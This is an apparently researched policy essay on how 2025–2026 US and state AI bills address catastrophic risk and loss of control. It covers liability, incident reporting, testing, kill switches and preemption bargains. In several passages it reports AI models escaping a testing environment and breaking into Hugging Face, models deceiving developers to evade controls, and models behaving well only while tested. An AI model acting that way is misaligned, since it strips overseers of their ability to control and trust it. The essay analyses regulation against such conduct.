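If a law on everyday concerns takes the place of one on catastrophic risk, that matters less if it also makes catastrophe less likely. Several things have to go wrong before a model in charge of a company's research copies itself onto outside computers. The company has to train a model that is able and inclined to escape, and give it access to the company's systems. Staff have to miss the warning signs and, by the time they notice, be unable or unwilling to shut the model down. A law reduces the risk of loss of control if it makes at least one of these failures less likely.

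An age limit for chatbots affects none of them. It restricts who may use a model that a company has decided to sell, but a model may escape control before it is ever sold. California's SB 1119 does require independent audits, which gets companies used to inspection, but the auditors only check what chatbots tell teenagers.

Layoff notices also do almost nothing to guard against catastrophe. Large US employers have had to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs since 1989, and an AI version of that rule would make them disclose whether software had replaced the workers. This would help only if a frontier developer reported that AI had replaced its own researchers, because AI that develops AI could improve faster than people can check it. But a developer could avoid the notice by not hiring new researchers instead of laying off current ones. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as the Office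 of Congressman Whitesides describes it, would have federal officials directly track AI that does AI research.

Product liability helps somewhat. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and make developers and deployers liable for them. A company that expects to pay for damage its models cause has a reason to watch them more closely. But a law about products that companies sell might not cover a model that escapes during a test, as OpenAI's did.

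Liability's incentive also gets weaker as the danger grows, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1 percent risk of an accident that would do $100 trillion of damage, close to the world's annual economic output. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the owners' expected loss is at most $5 billion, or half a percent of the damage. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Liability is better suited to break-ins on the scale of the one at Hugging Face, and it may prevent some disasters by making companies fix the causes of small accidents.

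Incident reporting makes it more likely that people outside the company notice warning signs. It can't prevent the first escape, but it can prevent a second if regulators warn other developers. The most detailed proposal is in the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers would have to report any theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of control, and actual harm from a catastrophic risk. They would also have to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, unless it did so in a designed evaluation. OpenAI's models were in a test when they reached Hugging Face, so the company would have had to report the break-in as a loss of control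 rather than as deception.

Reporting rules work only if someone checks that companies follow them. California's SB 53 of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, said it "does a little, not enough".

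Testing can keep a dangerous model away from the public, and a test before internal use could also keep it out of the company's research systems. Models that recognize a test may behave well only until it ends, so regulators would also need enough staff to watch what models do afterwards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a testing requirement binds developers only to the extent that the federal testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has the staff and tools to keep pace with every release. The institute thinks that, with only about five frontier developers to assess, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

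Shutdown requirements deal with the last failure, the inability to stop a model. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. A switch works on the company's own servers, so staff would have to notice the danger and use it before the model copied itself elsewhere. The requirement is much more useful with monitoring than without it.

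Some everyday messages lead to these more useful laws. A candidate who attacks corporate power can ask for liability, reporting and government testing without changing her argument. One who campaigns on chatbots and children can ask for liability and audits, though the audits would probably focus on child safety. Campaigns about power bills and layoffs lead to the laws that do the least to protect against a runaway model, unless having fewer data centers would make AI less dangerous.

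### Do fewer data centers mean slower AI?

Developers need enormous numbers of chips to train and run AI models, so a shortage of data centers to house those chips should slow AI progress. That would give researchers more time to learn how to control AI and lawmakers more time to act.

How much longer depends on the scale of the restrictions. Suppose US data center capacity would otherwise double in a year at a steady growth rate, and moratoria stop 45 percent of that growth, the share that Goldman Sachs thought short-term moratoria could affect. Capacity would then rise by 55 percent in the year. Without the moratoria it would have reached that level in about seven and a half months, so the industry would be about four and a half months behind.

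The most dangerous work might lose less time than that. Suppose developers with 100 units of capacity had planned to double it to 200 and use a fifth of that, 40 units, for training new models. With 155 units, they can still use 40 for training and take the whole loss from services for ordinary users. Chatbots would become slower or more expensive, but the next frontier model would arrive on schedule.

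Companies can also build data centers elsewhere, as Andy Masley says of local bans. A national moratorium would stop them from moving to the next county but not to another country. A law on developers would be harder to escape by moving abroad. The July version of the FRONTIER Act applied to any company operating in US interstate or foreign commerce that had trained a large enough model, so a company selling in Ohio could not avoid it by training in Abu Dhabi.

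A moratorium on data center construction also lets companies keep improving their training algorithms on the computers they already have. Paul Christiano asked for a halt to that algorithm work, not to construction. The months gained by a moratorium still have some value, but only if governments or researchers use them, and a movement that sees the moratorium as its victory may not ask them to.

Drift becomes a problem at that point. A member of Congress whose supporters oppose AI as such will find a moratorium easier to defend than a licensing agency, because those supporters may see licensing as government approval of something they hate. But general hostility to AI can also build support for strong frontier rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a December 2026 poll for Transformer in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Someone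 who wants AI to slow down because of layoffs could support a law that limits how fast developers increase their models' capabilities, but someone worried only about the noise of cooling fans has no reason to care about it.

Congress has shown little drift so far. Bernie Sanders wants both a data center moratorium and a ban on superintelligence, and the main bills of late 2026 regulate AI models rather than data centers.

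### Child safety in exchange for the frontier

Trade has the clearest evidence of the three, because lawmakers have repeatedly written it into their proposals. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee, facing doubts about whether budget rules allowed this, rewrote the provision so that states would have to comply to get more federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a five-year version that exempted laws on children's online safety. She abandoned it about a day later, after critics objected that the exemption would not protect those laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision.

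President Trump tried again with his executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Because a president can't cancel state laws by order, it told the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court and told two White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt them. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump takes aim at state artificial intelligence regulation with limited exceptions*, the draft was not to preempt state laws on "child safety protections", AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or states' own purchase and use of AI. The order left room for other exceptions.

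So the White House had already offered to let states regulate two of the subjects that campaigns would fight over in 2026, child safety and data centers, but it made no exception for catastrophic risk. The exceptions apply only to the proposed law, and the order's instruction to sue states has no similar list.

Exceptions like these weaken the opposition to preemption without giving anything to people who fear catastrophe. Suppose 60 House Republicans dislike preemption, 35 of them because they want to keep their states' child safety laws, 15 because of data centers and 10 because of frontier models. Exempting child safety laws and data centers would leave 10 opponents. A campaign that had opposed preemption only to protect children would then have no argument against it.

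Congress moved toward such a bargain in the summer of 2026. In June, Trahan and Obernolte released the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that would have blocked some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concluded that state laws on companion chatbots would survive, but that the draft could preempt state laws on frontier developers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by ArcaMax, welcomed the draft's attention to loss of control but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its preemption made it worse than nothing as written.

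The FRONTIER Act followed seven weeks later, which is remarkably fast for Congress, as the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes. It would have stopped states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as targets. The bill expressly preserved state laws protecting minors.

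This resembles a trade, but states would have got more than child safety in return. The bill would have replaced state frontier rules with federal ones that were stricter in some ways, adding emergency orders and continuous outside assessment of the largest developers. A legislator who feared loss of control could reasonably have voted for it. The main objection is that federal rules might fall behind. California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier laws within about a year, while Congress passed none, and under the bill states could no longer have stepped in when Congress was slow. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* adds that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

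By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would override state AI laws but also create a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That was far more than anyone had offered the states in 2025 in exchange for preemption, but many Democrats still refused. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that they considered the FRONTIER Act's preemption a nonstarter, and that Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, which included "constant oversight" of frontier models, didn't discuss preemption. The policy analyst Adam Thierer replied that there could be no compromise until she got serious about preemption.

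Safeguards can also be bargained away without preemption. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. He feared that Congress would pass it and then regard the subject as closed. In that case, a weak law on catastrophe, rather than a law on children or power bills, would take the place of a strong one.

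Hashim and Irwin judge that by mid-October the summer's break-ins and the resulting backlash had made preemption without a federal standard untenable. If they are right, the loss-of-control incidents did more than the data center ads to increase what senators would demand in exchange for preemption. Public opposition to the industry probably contributed too, because senators who expect voters to punish them for doing AI companies a favor will demand more in return.

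### When one child's death led to a wide law

Britain offers the best-known example of a narrow tragedy leading to broad regulation. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017 after viewing large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm on social media. Her father Ian began speaking publicly about her death in January 2019, and that April the government published plans to regulate online harms. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023.

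The Act goes far beyond self-harm, whereas a campaigner worried about substitution would have expected a law limited to suicide posts. Platforms must assess and reduce the risk of illegal material, including terrorism, child sexual abuse and fraud, and protect children from some legal material too. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

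The government had published a strategy on internet safety a month before Russell died, so the campaign in her name probably gave the law urgency and wider public attention rather than its original idea. Parliament narrowed the bill before passing it, dropping duties to protect adults from legal but harmful content. The law took nearly six years from her death to pass, which is longer than the period in which Christiano thinks an AI takeover is about as likely as not.

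The bigger problem with the comparison is that the Act widened to cover other harmful content on the same platforms. Terrorist videos and suicide posts appear on the same sites, and one regulator can inspect the same company for both. An AI model that escapes from a laboratory isn't online content, and a law on platforms gives Ofcom no authority over how developers test their models before release. In autumn 2026, after three years with a broad online safety law, Britain was still arguing about whether to have binding rules for frontier AI. The precedent is better evidence that a campaign about chatbots could lead to wider duties on chatbot companies than that it could lead to safeguards against loss of control.

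California is a closer match. In autumn 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and two weeks later SB 243, on companion chatbots. The legislature did not treat one as a replacement for the other. But Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, was working on catastrophic risk before the lawsuits over chatbots began. California therefore shows that the two kinds of law can pass together, but not that the campaign about children produced the law about catastrophe.

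Some members of Congress also work on both. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who wrote the bill to ban AI companions for minors, pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a chatbot bill in June with age estimation, crisis protocols and yearly child safety audits (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). Six months later he proposed a licensing system for frontier models. Voters wouldn't stop a legislator from working on both, since the participants in Engagious's dial tests supported safety rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe. But people who support a law without fearing what it prevents may not notice when their representative fails to pass it.

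Hashim and Irwin report that Micah Lasher, who beat Alex Bores in Manhattan after campaigning on housing and affordability, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. A candidate can evidently win on everyday concerns and then take a strong position on AI. But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act before the primary, so he probably held this view already, and nothing yet shows how he will vote on a law that the companies oppose.

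### The bills of December 2026

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That week, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a Senate vote on Kennedy's shutdown bill, the Sanders ban on superintelligence or Hawley's safety bill. Congress has not passed the chatbot ban either, so it has had no chance to substitute one law for the other.

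But the proposals had become much stronger. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act the same week. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The table is based on the account by Hashim and colleagues.

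| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Trahan, a Democrat | Schiff, a Democrat | Beyer and Jacobs, Democrats, and Maloy, a Republican |
| **Who evaluates models** | Licensed independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **What a developer must do before release** | No binding federal safety standard to meet | Get government approval | Pass tests against government standards, before internal use as well |
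| **Limits on the pace of development** | None | None | The regulator can set them |
| **Stronger state laws** | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a company's duties would grow with its size. Every developer that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report critical incidents and publish a report on each new model. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, and have it audited every year. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need a licensed outside organization to assess them continuously. If that organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development,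 release or internal use for 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days.

The assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This is a weak test for the models that worry people most, because a model expected to yield cures for several diseases could pass despite a high risk of disaster. In July the bill defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk of an AI-related incident that caused at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That definition would have covered disasters far smaller than extinction.

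The MONITOR Act would require approval before a model is released, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalizing what the Trump administration already does. If the requirement begins only at release, a company could keep using an unapproved model for its own research, which is the work a runaway model is most likely to be doing. The SAFE AI Act would close this gap by requiring tests before internal deployment too. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so OpenAI would presumably have had to compensate Hugging Face.

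The most unusual power in the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or the resources used to build them, and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. None of the laws that the everyday messages call for includes a comparable power.

Did these sponsors campaign on catastrophe? Schiff wasn't up for election in 2026, but he had written in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff 2026), that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind for years". Beyer, Jacobs and Trahan represent strongly Democratic districts, where the choice of message rarely decides a general election. The Public First network backed Maloy in her primary, in which an ad for her quoted Trump, and she later became the only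 Republican behind the strongest of the three bills.

Supporters of everyday messages can fairly cite her as a case where an ad on another issue helped keep a useful legislator in office. But the network chose her because she had already worked on AI regulation, so the ad didn't need to change her views. Money from the other side didn't determine a legislator's position either. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Moran, who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

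Sponsors did talk about catastrophe when they presented their bills. Obernolte said that the FRONTIER Act would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, told reporters that a leading AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. In November Representative Sara Jacobs said that companies were writing their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments", in her office's release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Beyer mentioned the same incidents and the growing number of expert warnings, and nobody in that release mentioned electricity or children.

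The timing also supports this. Beyer and Jacobs previewed their bill at a conference around the beginning of October, a month before the election. Every sponsor of the December bills was already in Congress, and the candidates who won in November by attacking data centers had not yet taken their seats. Several of the main sponsors were also specialists. Obernolte has a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, and Beyer began studying machine learning at university in his seventies. They needed a reason to move quickly more than they needed voters to tell them about the problem, and the break-ins gave them that reason.

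The election may matter more for its effect on who leads committees. Democrats won both chambers partly on the cost of living, and Cantwell, who wants constant oversight of frontier models, is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee. A committee chair decides which bills get hearings, so a Democrat who won on electricity prices can help a law on frontier models advance just by helping give the party its majority, even without having mentioned AI. This is the most direct route from an everyday campaign to a safeguard against catastrophe.

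It may not be enough to pass a law while Trump is president, and the need for Republican votes could bring preemption back. The revised FRONTIER Act already illustrates the difficulty. Trahan dropped its override of stronger state laws. Obernolte, who led the original with her, has not formally joined the new version, though she says they are still talking. A sponsor gives up little by leaving preemption out of a bill that has no votes yet. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so all three will have to be reintroduced after January 3.

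A strong law could also come too late. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its measures would take 18 months to begin. If Congress passed it at the end of 2027, those measures would start in mid-2029. Christiano's 50-50 forecast implies about a 44 percent chance of a takeover before then. The White House can act faster. Its Super Intelligence Force, led by Trump's director of national intelligence, gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors, which is one of the duties in the July FRONTIER Act. A later president could drop that demand without asking Congress.
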